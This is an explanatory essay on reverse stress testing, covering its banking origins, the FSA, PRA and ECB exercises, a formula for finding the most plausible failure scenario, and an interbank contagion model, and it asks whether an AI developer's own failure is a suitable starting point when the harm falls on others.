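# Where a reverse stress test should start when the harm falls outside the company

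## What a reverse stress test is and why its starting point matters

In a stress test, an organisation works out how it would fare if conditions turned severe. Banks run them routinely, partly because their supervisors require it. In a reverse stress test, the organisation assumes it has already failed and works out what could have caused the failure.

The method comes from banking, where the assumed failure is the bank's own. It is less clear whether it suits a company that develops artificial intelligence, because the worst failures people fear from such a company would mostly harm others, and the company might survive them unharmed or even richer. The first step, deciding what to assume has gone wrong, therefore matters a good deal.

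### From scenario to loss, and back again

The Basel Committee, through which bank supervisors agree international standards, describes an ordinary stress test as an evaluation of a bank's finances under a "severe but plausible scenario" (*Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision*, 2009). The test starts with a chosen shock. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2026) gives two standard examples: interest rates rise by 300 basis points (three percentage points), or stock markets fall by 30%. The bank's analysts estimate the loss the shock would cause across everything the bank owns and has lent. Managers then compare that loss with the bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

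In an ordinary stress test, whoever picks the shock determines much of the result. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee found that banks' supposedly severe scenarios had typically produced losses no larger than a quarter's earnings. Risk managers who wanted harsher scenarios struggled to get senior managers to agree, and boards often regarded extreme scenarios as implausible. Anyone who dislikes the result of an ordinary test can easily dismiss it by disputing the assumptions.

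A reverse stress test starts from the loss, so nobody can dismiss it at the outset by calling the shock far-fetched. Under the current definition, in the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), a bank takes "a pre-defined adverse outcome for an institution" and identifies scenarios that could lead to it. The Committee's examples of such outcomes are insolvency, illiquidity (the bank cannot pay what it owes on time) and a breach of regulatory ratios. Because the outcome must be one "for an institution", a depositor's lost savings or a borrower's lost job can enter the exercise only as a cause of the bank's trouble.

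That focus dates back to *Containing Systemic Risk*, the report from which supervisors took the idea of reverse stress testing. CRMPG III, a private group of financial firms, published it in August 2008. Executives from Goldman Sachs and HSBC chaired the group, and one member came from Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt the following month. The group proposed that a firm assume it had lost many billions of dollars over a short period, then work backward, using the positions it actually held, to how the loss could have happened. A loss that large would very probably involve contagion, trouble that spreads between firms and markets, which ordinary stress tests tended to leave out.

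But CRMPG III recommended looking for contagion "that could cause a significant stress event to the firm". The exercise did not include the effects of the firm's own collapse on everyone else, even though the document was about systemic risk.

Nine months later, the Basel Committee credited the group and included reverse stress tests in its own 2009 principles. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced those, and the definition quoted above dates from January 2026. The method is still in use. According to Banca d'Italia's *La BCE pubblica i risultati della prova di stress inversa* (2026), 110 euro-area banks took part in a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk, and the European Central Bank published the results that July.

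### How the exercise runs

A reverse stress test starts by assuming a failure, called the endpoint. In an example slightly expanded from one the Basel Committee used in 2009, a bank before the financial crisis owns many complex securities built out of loans, and it assumes that losses on them have wiped out its capital. Its staff then search for scenarios that would lead to this endpoint. House prices might fall across the country at the same time, or buyers for the securities might disappear, so that the bank could sell only at ruinously low prices.

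There will be many such routes, some of them absurd, so the staff have to rank them by plausibility. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains why with the example of a self-driving car. An oncoming driver can always swerve into the car's lane at the last moment and cause a crash that no software could avoid. Failure is nearly always possible, so an unranked list of ways it could happen gives an engineer little to act on.

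The next step is to look for weaknesses. In the Committee's example, the bank would have checked whether its hedges, the contracts meant to offset its losses, would still work in a frozen market where the firms on the other side of those contracts were also in difficulty. If not, the bank has to change its plan, perhaps by holding fewer of the securities, holding more capital, or buying protection from financially stronger firms.

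The plausibility ranking is probably the least reliable part of all this. The Committee warned that estimating the probability of stress events in advance is problematic because the statistical relationships behind the estimates tend to break down under stress. Before the crisis, most senior managers saw little value in reverse stress testing because the events seemed so remote. A plausibility ranking can bring back that complacency, which is one reason the Committee wanted expert judgement alongside the data.

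### The search as a formula

Let *s* stand for a scenario, written as a list of numbers: how far house prices fall, how far interest rates rise, and so on. Let *f*(*s*) measure how plausible the scenario is, let *L*(*s*) be the company's loss in it, and let *ℓ* be the loss that counts as failure. The reverse stress test is then a search:

> find the *s* that makes *f*(*s*) as large as possible, among all scenarios with *L*(*s*) ≥ *ℓ*.

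*Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) uses essentially this form, with *L* as the loss on a portfolio. In *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) replace the loss with a bank's capital ratio (its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets) and look for the most probable scenario that pushes the ratio down to a set floor. They call this scenario the design point, a term from structural engineering for the most likely way a structure can fail.

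Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the answer lies exactly on the threshold. If a scenario makes the company lose more than *ℓ*, slightly milder shocks would still make it fail and would be more plausible, so the harsher scenario cannot be the best answer. Changing the threshold therefore changes the answer.

Hurlin and colleagues illustrate this, apparently unintentionally. The European Central Bank had asked banks what could deplete their core capital by at least 300 basis points. They translated this into a floor at 97% of the starting ratio, which is 14.55% for a bank that starts at 15%. But 300 basis points usually means three percentage points, which would put the floor at 12%. A far milder crisis would bring the bank down to 14.55% than to 12%.

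A single answer can leave out very different scenarios that are almost as plausible, so Hurlin and colleagues also collect every scenario that breaches the floor and comes within a chosen margin of the design point's plausibility.

Nothing in the mathematics requires *L* to be the company's loss. Put public harm, *H*(*s*), in its place, with *h* as the level of harm that counts as failure:

> find the *s* that makes *f*(*s*) as large as possible, among all scenarios with *H*(*s*) ≥ *h*.

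Aviation engineers already use a similar search. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to steer simulated flights toward the most likely path to a near mid-air collision. The search does not involve any company's balance sheet. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that researchers have since applied the technique to autonomous driving and language models. It also cautions that such methods may not cover every scenario and so cannot guarantee how a system will perform. A search that finds no failure is therefore some evidence of safety, but not proof.

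### Two overlapping sets of scenarios

The scenarios that ruin the company (*L*(*s*) ≥ *ℓ*) and the scenarios that harm the public (*H*(*s*) ≥ *h*) overlap, but neither set contains the other. An explosion at a fireworks warehouse can wreck the street and bankrupt the owner. A restaurant can lose its customers to a better one next door and close, which ruins its owner without harming the public. A dry cleaner can let solvent seep into the ground for years until the neighbours' wells are unfit to drink from, and still stay in business if nobody traces the leak.

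Perhaps the starting point wouldn't matter much if a search for scenarios that ruin the company also tended to find those that seriously harm the public. A toy example shows when such a search would miss them. Suppose only two things can go wrong for a company, a slump in demand (*x*) and a malfunction in its product (*y*). Both are measured in standard deviations, and each follows a bell curve independently of the other, so a scenario is more plausible the smaller *x*² + *y*² is. The company's loss is *L* = 3*x* + *y* and the harm to the public is *H* = *x* + 3*y*, so the slump mostly hurts the company and the malfunction mostly hurts the public. A value of 10 counts as failure for either measure.

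| Most plausible scenario in which... | *x* | *y* | Company loss | Public harm | *x*² + *y*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the company fails | 3 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| the public suffers serious harm | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| both happen | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |

A company that starts from its own failure finds the first row and prepares for a slump. Looking at somewhat less plausible scenarios helps, because it also finds the third row, which is a bit over a quarter as plausible as the first. But however far it widens the margin, it will never find the second row, which is exactly as plausible as the first. In that row the company loses only 6 and survives, and the search includes only scenarios in which it fails.

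The coefficients in this example were chosen to make the two sets differ. With others, the sets would nearly coincide. In real cases, the overlap depends on how much of the public's harm the company has to pay for. If a company paid for all the damage it did, and gained nothing from the same events, its loss would be at least as large as the harm. Every scenario with 10 of public harm would then show at least 10 of company loss, and a search starting from the company's own failure would find them all.

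External harm breaks that link. It is harm that falls on people other than the company's owners, lenders and staff, and that the company does not fully pay for. The dry cleaner pays nothing because nobody can prove where the solvent came from. Other companies are judgment-proof, meaning that the harm exceeds what their assets could pay for.

### Choosing where to start

A company endpoint defines failure by what happens to the company, such as insolvency or a loss of market confidence. The Basel definition uses company endpoints, and so does the UK rule that has banks assume their own business plan has become unviable. Such endpoints are convenient because the company can find most of the information it needs in its own accounts.

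A public-harm endpoint defines failure by the harm to people outside the company, such as deaths, economic damage or irreversible loss. These are the outcomes people worry about, but they are much harder to work backward from, because the path from a company's mistake to a stranger's injury depends on conditions the company doesn't control and may know little about.

Engineers often settle for an intermediate endpoint, an event inside the company's system that comes before public harm and stands in for it. Damage to a reactor core is one example. Another is the near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) counts whenever two planes pass within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally, even if nobody is hurt. This endpoint works because two aircraft cannot collide without first coming that close, so it covers every collision. But it misses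 some deaths, such as those in a plane that dives to avoid another, keeps its distance and hits the ground. An intermediate endpoint is only as good as its connection to the harm it stands in for, and for an AI system it is far from obvious which event to use.

So when a company's failures harm others, the first step is to define the endpoint by deciding whose losses count, how much loss it takes, and where the endpoint falls on the path from malfunction to injury.

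The other question is who can run a test from that endpoint. CRMPG III wanted senior people from a firm's income-producing and control functions to work from its actual positions, which makes sense when the loss is the firm's. Public harm depends on other facts, such as how many households drink from the wells. Motive is also a problem. The Basel Committee expects a bank's own scenarios to reflect its board's appetite for risk, and leaves it to public authorities to stress-test for weaknesses across the whole financial system. A board can reasonably decide how much risk its shareholders should run, but it has a much weaker claim to decide that for the neighbours. A public authority has a better claim, but it may not know the company's systems well enough to find the ways they could fail.

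## Bank supervisors: failure as the bank's own loss

Bank supervisors have had to specify an endpoint in writing, and have done so in different ways. The United Kingdom's regulator described failure in general terms and left each firm to work out what that would mean in its own case. The European Central Bank (ECB) set the same number for every bank. In both exercises the assumed loss is the bank's, even though the supervisors wanted the tests partly for the public's benefit.

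### A bank can fail before its money runs out

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks and insurers, proposed reverse stress tests in 2008, the year after a run on the mortgage lender Northern Rock. Risk.net reported in *FSA plans reverse stress tests* that the regulator thought firms' existing tests were too weak to prevent another such crisis. The tests often assumed that market trouble would be brief, and most firms had not used them to question their underlying business. The FSA made its rule in December 2009 and gave firms 12 months to comply.

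The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took over bank supervision from the FSA in 2013. Its *Reverse stress testing* requires a firm to "test its business plan to failure". The firm must identify circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk is higher than the firm is willing to run, the firm must address it.

Failure here means the point at which the market loses confidence in the firm, so that it can no longer do business. Its trading partners might refuse to deal with it, or its shareholders might refuse to put in more money. That can happen "well before the firm's financial resources are exhausted".

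Suppose a bank has £100 billion of sound loans and owes £94 billion, so that on paper it has £6 billion of capital. Of its debts, £40 billion falls due within a month. If lenders hear a rumour and refuse to renew that £40 billion, the bank has to sell loans quickly at whatever price it can get, and it may fail within days. A test that starts from exhausted capital identifies events that would cost the bank £6 billion, while one that starts from lost confidence also identifies the rumour.

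This makes the search harder, because the loss that counts as failure (*ℓ* in the earlier formula) now varies with what other people believe about the bank. But it also widens the endpoint beyond insolvency, since anything that frightens off customers, lenders or shareholders can qualify.

In the consultation version of *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), the FSA told insurers that failure might also begin with a bad audit opinion or with the supervisor withdrawing the firm's authorisation. Either could start "an inexorable move" towards the end of the business. The FSA also distinguished reverse stress testing from the "1 in 200" test, which checks whether an insurer has enough capital to survive a very bad year. A reverse stress test was supposed to find failures that extra capital might not prevent.

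The May 2023 version of *Reverse stress testing* (2015), the PRA's current guidance for banks, still uses this definition almost word for word.

### What the regulator told firms

Firms had many questions about the rule, so the FSA held two rounds of sessions in 2010 to answer them. It published the answers in April 2011 as *Reverse stress-testing surgeries*.

Firms wanted to know how to identify the point at which a business fails. The FSA told them they could start from any of the three stages of a real failure. The first is a cause, such as the market noticing that the firm has bet too heavily on a risky sector. The second is a consequence, such as other firms refusing to trade with it except on ruinous terms. The third is the impact, when the firm cannot take on new business and its income dries up.

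The choice of starting point probably matters more than that answer suggests. Suppose a mortgage lender has lent heavily against city-centre flats. If its test starts from investors noticing this exposure, it has more or less assumed that flats are the cause. If the test starts from the lender being unable to issue new mortgages, it will still find the flats, but it may also find a computer failure that locks staff out for two months, or a court ruling that voids the standard contract. The further along the chain of events a test begins, the more possible causes there are to sort through.

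When firms asked how to define the failure of their business, the FSA told them to decide for themselves and offered no template. This makes some sense, because an insurer and a trading firm fail in different ways and their own managers should know how. But under the rule the firm also judges the result against its own appetite for risk, so the firm sets both the definition of failure and the standard for judging the result. The FSA could still send back a poor test with comments, and it could order a firm to act if the firm's failure would threaten the FSA's statutory objectives.

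A scenario counted only if the firm still failed after doing everything it could currently do to save itself. If the mortgage lender could survive by selling a subsidiary, that scenario didn't count, although the FSA was interested in near misses that had exposed a serious problem. For the remaining scenarios, the firm had to look for ways to strengthen its existing rescue measures or prepare new ones, until the same events would no longer make it fail.

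The FSA wanted firms to look three to five years ahead and consider both slow and sudden declines. Firms were to start with a wide set of scenarios and narrow it to the most likely ones, given that the business fails, which is the same search as in the earlier formula. They could rank the scenarios instead of working out probabilities.

Ranking scenarios avoids a lot of false precision, because nobody has good data on how often a bank's business model collapses. But a board cannot tell from a ranking whether the risk is "unacceptably high", which the rule requires it to decide. The top scenario might have a one in ten chance of happening, or one in ten thousand, and the ranking would be the same.

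### When caution counts as a danger

Firms also asked whether they could include scenarios in which they took too little risk and lost out to competitors. The FSA said yes, if that could cause the business to fail, for example by reducing its income.

This is reasonable for a bank, because a lender that turns away nearly everyone will not earn enough to pay its staff. But an AI developer might have to decide whether to release a model now or test it for another six months while its competitors press on. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that a catastrophe would always destroy the company, which is the most favorable case for using the company's failure as the endpoint.

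| | Chance that competitors ruin the company | Chance that the model causes a catastrophe | Chance that the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Test for six more months | 30% | 0.01% | 30.01% |

Waiting would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 90%, but it would nearly triple the company's chance of failing. If the company looks only at its own survival, it should therefore release now.

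This result arises because a company can fail only once. Going bankrupt because a competitor took its customers counts the same as going bankrupt after a disaster that killed thousands, so the more common kind of bankruptcy ranks higher. A ranked list of threats would put losing the race at the top and the catastrophe near the bottom, if it included the catastrophe at all. The usual explanation for such a result, that the company escapes the consequences of the harm it does, doesn't apply here because every catastrophe destroys the company.

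Instead of hurrying, the developer could find a quicker way to test, find investors who are willing to wait, or press for a rule that slows its competitors too. Capital requirements set by its supervisor also limit a bank that is tempted to take more risk to keep up. Without some such outside limit, an AI developer that ran the FSA's test could end up with an argument for hurrying, approved by its own risk managers. The finding would still be useful to a regulator, who would presumably want to know that a company believes it could not stay in business if it alone were careful.

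### The European Central Bank fixes the loss

The ECB left much less to the banks. Under the plan it announced in July 2025, supervisors would set the outcome and the banks would devise the scenarios (Insurance Journal, *ECB Stress Test to Ask Banks Which Geopolitical Risks Would Hurt*, 2025).

The outcome was a fall of at least 300 basis points (3 percentage points) in a bank's CET1 ratio, the core capital ratio from the earlier example. CET1 (Common Equity Tier 1) consists mostly of shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. The ratio divides this capital by the bank's assets, weighted so that riskier ones count for more. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have to lose about €3 billion for its ratio to fall that far.

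That bank would be poorer but still open, so the ECB's endpoint is a serious loss, some way short of failure as the FSA defined it. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains the choice of 300 basis points. Supervisors looked at EU banking sectors that had lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, which included the global financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis. The median fall was around 225 to 250 basis points, so 300 was "conservative but not excessively severe". Banks could choose a larger loss, and around 20% of them did. The calibration uses only the capital that banks lost in those years, not the heavy job losses the two crises also caused.

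Each bank then wrote its own geopolitical scenario. The ECB required the one most relevant and material to that bank, which it distinguished from the most likely one. Banks traced the damage through three channels: financial markets, the real economy (such as trade and commodities), and safety and security (physical destruction and cyberattacks).

The ECB also told banks not to assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved, though they could assume that central banks would change interest rates. The ECB reasoned that prudent managers should not count on a rescue. Because a government rescue shifts part of a bank's loss to taxpayers and improves the bank's own figures, ruling out new rescues also kept that part of the loss inside the test.

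Neither supervisor used the results to set capital directly. The ECB ruled out any change to its capital guidance, though it may consider weaknesses in how a bank ran the test when it sets that bank's capital requirement. The FSA took a similar position in 2011. This presumably helps keep banks candid, since a bank that designs its own failure scenario would have a reason to choose a convenient one if the results determined its capital.

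### What 110 banks came up with

The most common triggers were military conflicts, supply chain disruptions, economic sanctions, loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. Among conflicts, banks most often named an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait. The losses came mainly from loans that borrowers could not repay, or from lower net interest income, the gap between what a bank earns on its loans and what it pays for its funding.

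Because the ECB had fixed the loss at 300 basis points, the result was how severe a scenario each bank needed to reach it. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others. A bank that reaches the target only in an outlandish scenario may be very safe, or its models may barely respond to shocks, which the ECB said would be a cause for concern. The scenario alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The same doubt would apply to any company whose staff reported that they could hardly think of a way for it to fail.

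The clearest weakness concerned liquidity, the ability to pay debts as they fall due. Supervisors measure it with the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money likely to leave during 30 days of stress. In the banks' scenarios, the median ratio fell from 186% to 163% over a year, still well above the 100% minimum. Several banks assumed a large loss of capital but projected no meaningful strain on liquidity.

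This part of the results fits least well with the British definition of failure. A bank that has lost three percentage points of capital during a war might expect some of its lenders to lose confidence in it. The FSA required firms to start from that reaction, whereas the ECB asked banks to work it out afterwards, and some seem to have assumed that almost nobody would react. The ECB concluded that many banks' stress tests do not capture the link between capital and liquidity well.

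Banks were also too optimistic about how they would recover. When the ECB asked what they would do if their scenario came true, 59% said they would suspend or cut dividends, 40% would sell loans or other assets, and 22% would raise new capital. Most of these plans look sensible for one bank, but if dozens of banks sell similar loans in the same month, prices will fall and the sales will raise less than any of them expected. Some banks had nevertheless assumed ambitious prices.

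### A crisis in the middle of the test

The ECB gave banks the task in early December 2025. In late February 2026, war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, raised the threat of a global energy shock. Pielichata (2026) reports in *Crisis?*, an article published by both Risk.net and Central Banking, that ECB officials "felt vindicated" in their choice of subject. But some banks had focused mainly on tariffs, and the headline was that the test had missed the closure of the strait.

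Tariffs probably appealed because they were upending world trade when the ECB announced the exercise, and everyone in a bank already had an opinion about the danger they posed. A reverse stress test starts from the loss so that people don't anchor on familiar dangers like this, but that worked only partly here. A bank that has to explain a loss of 300 basis points is still likely to think first of whatever is in the news.

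The ECB reported that about a quarter of the banks had explicitly named a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the strait, which is better than the headline implies. *2026 ECB geopolitical stress test results* (2026), by the consultancy KPMG, notes that most banks had settled on their scenarios well before the fighting began. A few may not have, so the figure is a slightly doubtful measure of foresight.

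KPMG also gave the banks a better defence. Many of them had modelled a sharp rise in energy prices, which would bankrupt businesses, put people out of work and so lead to unpaid loans. Even if they had imagined a different cause, they had examined the weakness that the war then exposed. That was most of the purpose of the exercise, because a reverse stress test isn't a forecast.

A bank that had thought only about tariffs is harder to excuse, because a tariff and an oil shock hurt different borrowers. Even the energy scenarios had a gap, because the war also interrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, which many factories and farms depend on. KPMG found that few banks had the data to work out which of their borrowers would run short. KPMG advises banks on such matters, so it has some interest in finding gaps, but this one is believable because a bank that knows what a fertiliser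 maker owes it may not know where the company gets its materials.

The economist Andreas Grünbichler raised a different objection. He called the design "elegant", but argued that only a market can show what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and that no such market exists (Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price*). The FSA's rankings have a similar problem. A bank can learn how it might lose €3 billion and still not know whether preventing that loss is worth €10 million or €500 million. A market price would help it decide, but would reflect only the bank's own loss and not what the same war did to anyone else.

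### Does the bank's loss lead to everyone else's?

This may not matter much, because a bank that looks for what could make it fail will find wider disasters anyway. The Basel Committee argued in 2009 that a reverse stress test pushes firms beyond normal business conditions and "leads to events with contagion and systemic implications". The argument is persuasive for a large bank, which lends to so many kinds of borrower that one bankrupt builder or one bad harvest hardly affects it. Almost anything big enough to make it fail would also hurt many other people.

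The ECB's results fit this argument but are weak evidence for it, because the ECB had told banks to write about geopolitics, which ruled out most small disasters confined to one bank. Firms that choose their own scenarios may pick narrower ones. The FSA's example of a fast route to failure was the discovery of a large internal fraud, which can destroy a firm and leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged.

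British guidance on contagion has also become weaker. Under the PRA's older text, inherited from the FSA, a firm "should consider" scenarios in which the failure of a major trading partner, or the market turmoil that follows a big firm's collapse, brings it down. In the current version, the PRA has changed this to "could consider".

The FSA had a more direct public reason for its rule. Hamilton (2010) reported that Paul Sharma, its director of prudential policy, told firms to find out what could make them fail and to manage those risks to protect consumers and confidence in the market. This treats a bank's failure as a proxy for harm to its customers, much as a near mid-air collision is a proxy for a crash. The proxy works well for depositors, who lose their savings only if the bank fails, but it doesn't cover customers whom a thriving bank overcharges for years.

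Since other people's harm counts only when it comes back to the bank as a loss, it helps to write down how much of it does. Let *H*ᵢ(*s*) be the damage that scenario *s* does to person *i*, before anyone works out who bears the cost, and let *w*ᵢ be the share of it that ends up with the bank. Let *D*(*s*) be losses that reach the bank in other ways, such as fraud. Then

> *L*(*s*) = *D*(*s*) + *w*₁*H*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*H*₂(*s*) + ...

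Public harm is the same sum without *D* or the weights. Suppose a flood destroys two uninsured farms, each worth €1 million. The first farmer owes the bank €600,000 and cannot repay any of it, so the weight is 0.6. The second farmer has no loan, so the weight is zero. The flood does €2 million of damage, but the bank loses €600,000, and it would lose the same amount if the second farmer also drowned.

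The ECB's results reflect these weights. They break down the damage from each kind of trigger by industry, measured by the rise in the share of loans that had gone bad. Military conflicts were particularly hard on agriculture and on accommodation and food services. A war therefore appears in the results as farms and hotels that have stopped repaying their loans, and the health sector appears as another group of borrowers.

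The banks treated cyberattacks the same way. When the ECB asked about operational disruption, 86 of the 110 banks listed cyberattacks. Several of the other 24 had imagined attacks on critical infrastructure outside the bank, and counted the effects mostly as credit risk. If hackers shut down a power grid, for example, the bank would count the loans its borrowers couldn't repay. This was reasonable, since the ECB was asking about the banks' capital and hadn't asked them to count casualties.

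A reverse stress test that starts from the company's own failure can lead it to plan a response that makes things worse for others. Half of the ECB's banks planned to reduce or stop new business if their scenario came true, and 47% planned to tighten their lending criteria. These steps protect a bank's capital, but they make borrowing harder for a shopkeeper who needs a loan to get through the energy crisis.

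Banks are probably also the easiest case for the Basel Committee's argument. A bank's main assets are debts owed to it, so it has a small stake in the finances of many households and businesses, and when enough of them are in trouble, so is the bank. An AI developer is owed few such debts. If its model helped to cause a disaster in a country where it had no customers, its stake in most of the people harmed would be close to zero, and the harm would reach the company mainly through lawsuits, lost reputation or government action.

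The government can change that. Insurers regulated by the FSA had to treat the loss of their authorisation as a possible start of failure. If a regulator were certain to close any company that seriously harmed the public, every such harm would likewise become a route to the company's own failure, and a test that starts from that failure would find them all. In practice, the regulator has to discover the harm, trace it to the right company and be willing to close that company, and the company can discount the threat if it doubts that any of these will happen. Even a fully credible threat would not solve the competition problem, because a developer can still fail only once.

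A supervisor who collects many firms' tests can learn things that no single firm could. The FSA planned to look across its firms for common causes of failure, such as an outsourcing provider that several of them used. The ECB's results suggest this was a good idea, since 44 banks listed disruption at an outside provider among their operational risks. If many of them depended on the same provider, its collapse would be a much larger event than any of their separate tests had shown.

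By collecting the tests, a supervisor can also learn about some of the harm that firms do to one another. If one bank names another as something that could ruin it, the supervisor learns about damage that the other bank's own test left out. With enough tests, the supervisor could roughly map which firms endanger which others. Households and shopkeepers don't file reverse stress tests, so they would appear on that map only as borrowers.

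## A model of 44 banks: failure as loss across the system

A supervisor with good information on which banks endanger which others could run one reverse stress test on the whole network, instead of collecting a separate test from each bank. Grigat and Caccioli (2017) worked out a way to do this in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*. They assumed that every bank in a network of 44 had lost at least a given share of its equity (what it owns minus what it owes), then solved for the smallest outside shock that could have caused those losses. They found no earlier research that had used reverse stress testing to study risk across a network of banks.

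### How a loss spreads

Banks lend to one another. When a bank loses equity, it becomes less likely to repay, so its debts are worth less even if it hasn't missed a payment. The banks that lent to it write down those loans and lose equity themselves, which makes their own debts less safe, and so on. Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the network*, point out that in the crisis of 2007 and 2008 such write-downs cost much more than actual defaults did. They use a model called DebtRank to follow these losses from bank to bank, and so do Grigat and Caccioli:

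> *h*ᵢ(*t*) = *β* × [Λᵢ₁*h*₁(*t*−1) + Λᵢ₂*h*₂(*t*−1) + ...] + *u*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the share of its starting equity that bank *i* has lost by step *t*, and *u*ᵢ(*t*) is the part of that loss from outside the network, for example from bad mortgages. Λᵢⱼ is the amount bank *i* has lent to bank *j*, divided by bank *i*'s equity. These numbers form the matrix of interbank leverages. *β* is the percentage by which a loan loses value when the borrower loses 1% of its equity.

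Suppose a bank with €10 billion of equity has lent €15 billion to another bank, and *β* is 1. If the borrower loses 2% of its equity, the loan loses 2% of its value, or €0.3 billion. The lender therefore loses 3% of its equity, a larger share than the borrower lost.

In a network of 44 banks, losses travel along many routes, some of which shrink them while others enlarge them. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, *λ*ₘₐₓ, summarizes the combined effect. If losses keep circulating, their pattern across the banks eventually settles, and each further round multiplies them by *β* × *λ*ₘₐₓ. A shock fades out if this product is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1.

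Grigat and Caccioli measure the size of the outside shock by adding up the squares of its changes, over all banks and all steps:

> *K* = sum of [*u*ᵢ(*t*) − *u*ᵢ(*t*−1)]²

The reverse stress test finds the shocks that minimize *K* while every bank ends up losing at least *ℓ*. *K* serves roughly the same purpose as plausibility in the earlier formula. The match is only rough because the two risks in the toy example were independent, whereas a recession hits most banks' borrowers at the same time, so outside losses at different banks are not.

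The endpoint is also a little odd. Every bank has to lose its share, so a crisis that wiped out 22 of the banks and left the other 22 untouched would not count as failure.

### Two steps by hand

The mathematics is easy to follow if all the banks are identical. Each then has the same amplification factor *λ*, which is *β* times its total lending to other banks as a multiple of its equity. Let the target loss be 0.1, or 10% of equity, and let there be two steps. Each bank suffers an outside loss of *a* in the first step and a further outside loss of *b* in the second. By the end, the network has also passed on the first loss, multiplied by *λ*. So the problem is:

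> make *a*² + *b*² as small as possible, with (1 + *λ*)*a* + *b* ≥ 0.1.

The first loss counts for more because it has time to spread. The cheapest solution therefore makes *a* larger than *b* by a factor of 1 + *λ*, and the cost for each bank is

> *K* = 0.1² / [(1 + *λ*)² + 1].

| Amplification factor *λ* | First outside loss (*a*) | Second outside loss (*b*) | Loss through the network (*λa*) | *K* |
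|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.0031 |
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.0014 |

In both rows, every bank ends up 10% poorer. Most of the loss comes from outside in the loosely linked system, but in the tightly linked one the banks cause more than half of each other's losses, so a smaller outside shock is enough to produce the same total.

The difference between the two systems is much larger with more steps. Over 20 steps, the same method gives a total outside loss of about 5.2% of equity when *λ* is 0.5, but only about 0.0025% when it is 1.5. For comparison, Grigat and Caccioli calculate that write-downs in 2008 came to about 26% of equity at Royal Bank of Scotland and about 42% at the Swiss bank UBS.

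The model assumes that banks never react, that lenders recover nothing from a failed borrower, and that no government steps in. Grigat and Caccioli call these assumptions strong and treat the results as a bound on how bad contagion could get. The results therefore don't show that a loss of 0.0025% could bring down a real banking system.

### A few banks carry most of the shock

The 44 banks made up a stock index of large European banks. Their accounts for 2015 gave each bank's equity, its total lending to other banks and its total borrowing from them, but not who had lent to whom. Grigat and Caccioli estimated the individual loans with an algorithm that spreads each bank's lending over the others until all the totals match. In the resulting network every bank lends to every other, which real banks don't do. They got similar results from a network with only 60% of the possible links, and from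 data for 2014 and 2016. The findings are therefore less likely to be an accident of one year's accounts, but all of these networks are still guesses about who owed money to whom.

The largest eigenvalue was 1.38. Studies that use DebtRank usually set *β* to 1, and at that value this network would amplify shocks. It would dampen them if *β* were below about 0.72. Grigat and Caccioli tried a range of values instead of estimating the true one, so they did not establish whether Europe's banks would amplify or dampen shocks.

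As the network approached the point where shocks grow, the smallest sufficient shock fell on fewer and fewer banks. This happened even though squaring makes a shock count as smaller when it is spread out. Hitting one bank for 10% of its equity counts as 0.01, while hitting ten banks for 1% each counts as only 0.001. The shock becomes concentrated because some banks have lent far more than others relative to their equity, and the concentration disappears when all the banks are identical.

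Grigat and Caccioli also applied the shocks in the model only to the banks with the largest shares of *K*. When *β* × *λ*ₘₐₓ was 1.5, shocking five of these banks was enough to produce roughly 70% of the total loss. Shocking five random banks had no such effect, although this comparison favors the top five a bit because they also receive the largest shocks. The preprint gives 70% for five banks in the text but 50% for ten banks in a figure caption. The published version gives 70% for five in both places, so that is presumably the intended figure. The result describes a hypothetical system with more leverage than the real one, since *β* cannot exceed 1 and the real system's *λ*ₘₐₓ was 1.38.

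They then used the ranking to try to make the system safer. They added 5% to the banks' total equity and divided the extra equity in proportion to each bank's share of *K*. For comparison, they gave every bank 5% more equity. When the network dampened shocks, the uniform increase worked slightly better. When it amplified shocks, the targeted policy reduced losses significantly more. Returns diminished quickly, so raising the extra capital from 1% to 2% helped much more than from 4% to 5%.

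A 5% increase is small compared with what European banks had recently managed. Their average core capital ratio was 8.9% when 2010 ended and had risen by about half, to 13.2%, five years later. But the experiment tested the targeted policy against the same scenario used to choose its targets. A different crisis might have started at other banks, and the extra money would then have been at the wrong ones.

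### Dividing up the responsibility

A system endpoint lets a regulator compare how much each member contributes to the loss and demand more from those that contribute most. Company endpoints, such as the ones in the bank rules, don't allow this comparison because each covers only one company. Grigat and Caccioli's ranking looks sensible. Its top 15 included ten of the 15 European banks that regulators had classed as globally important in 2015, compared with about five expected by chance. The ranking was also fairly stable. When they randomly changed each bank's equity by up to 10% in either direction in the preprint, banks moved by less than one place on average.

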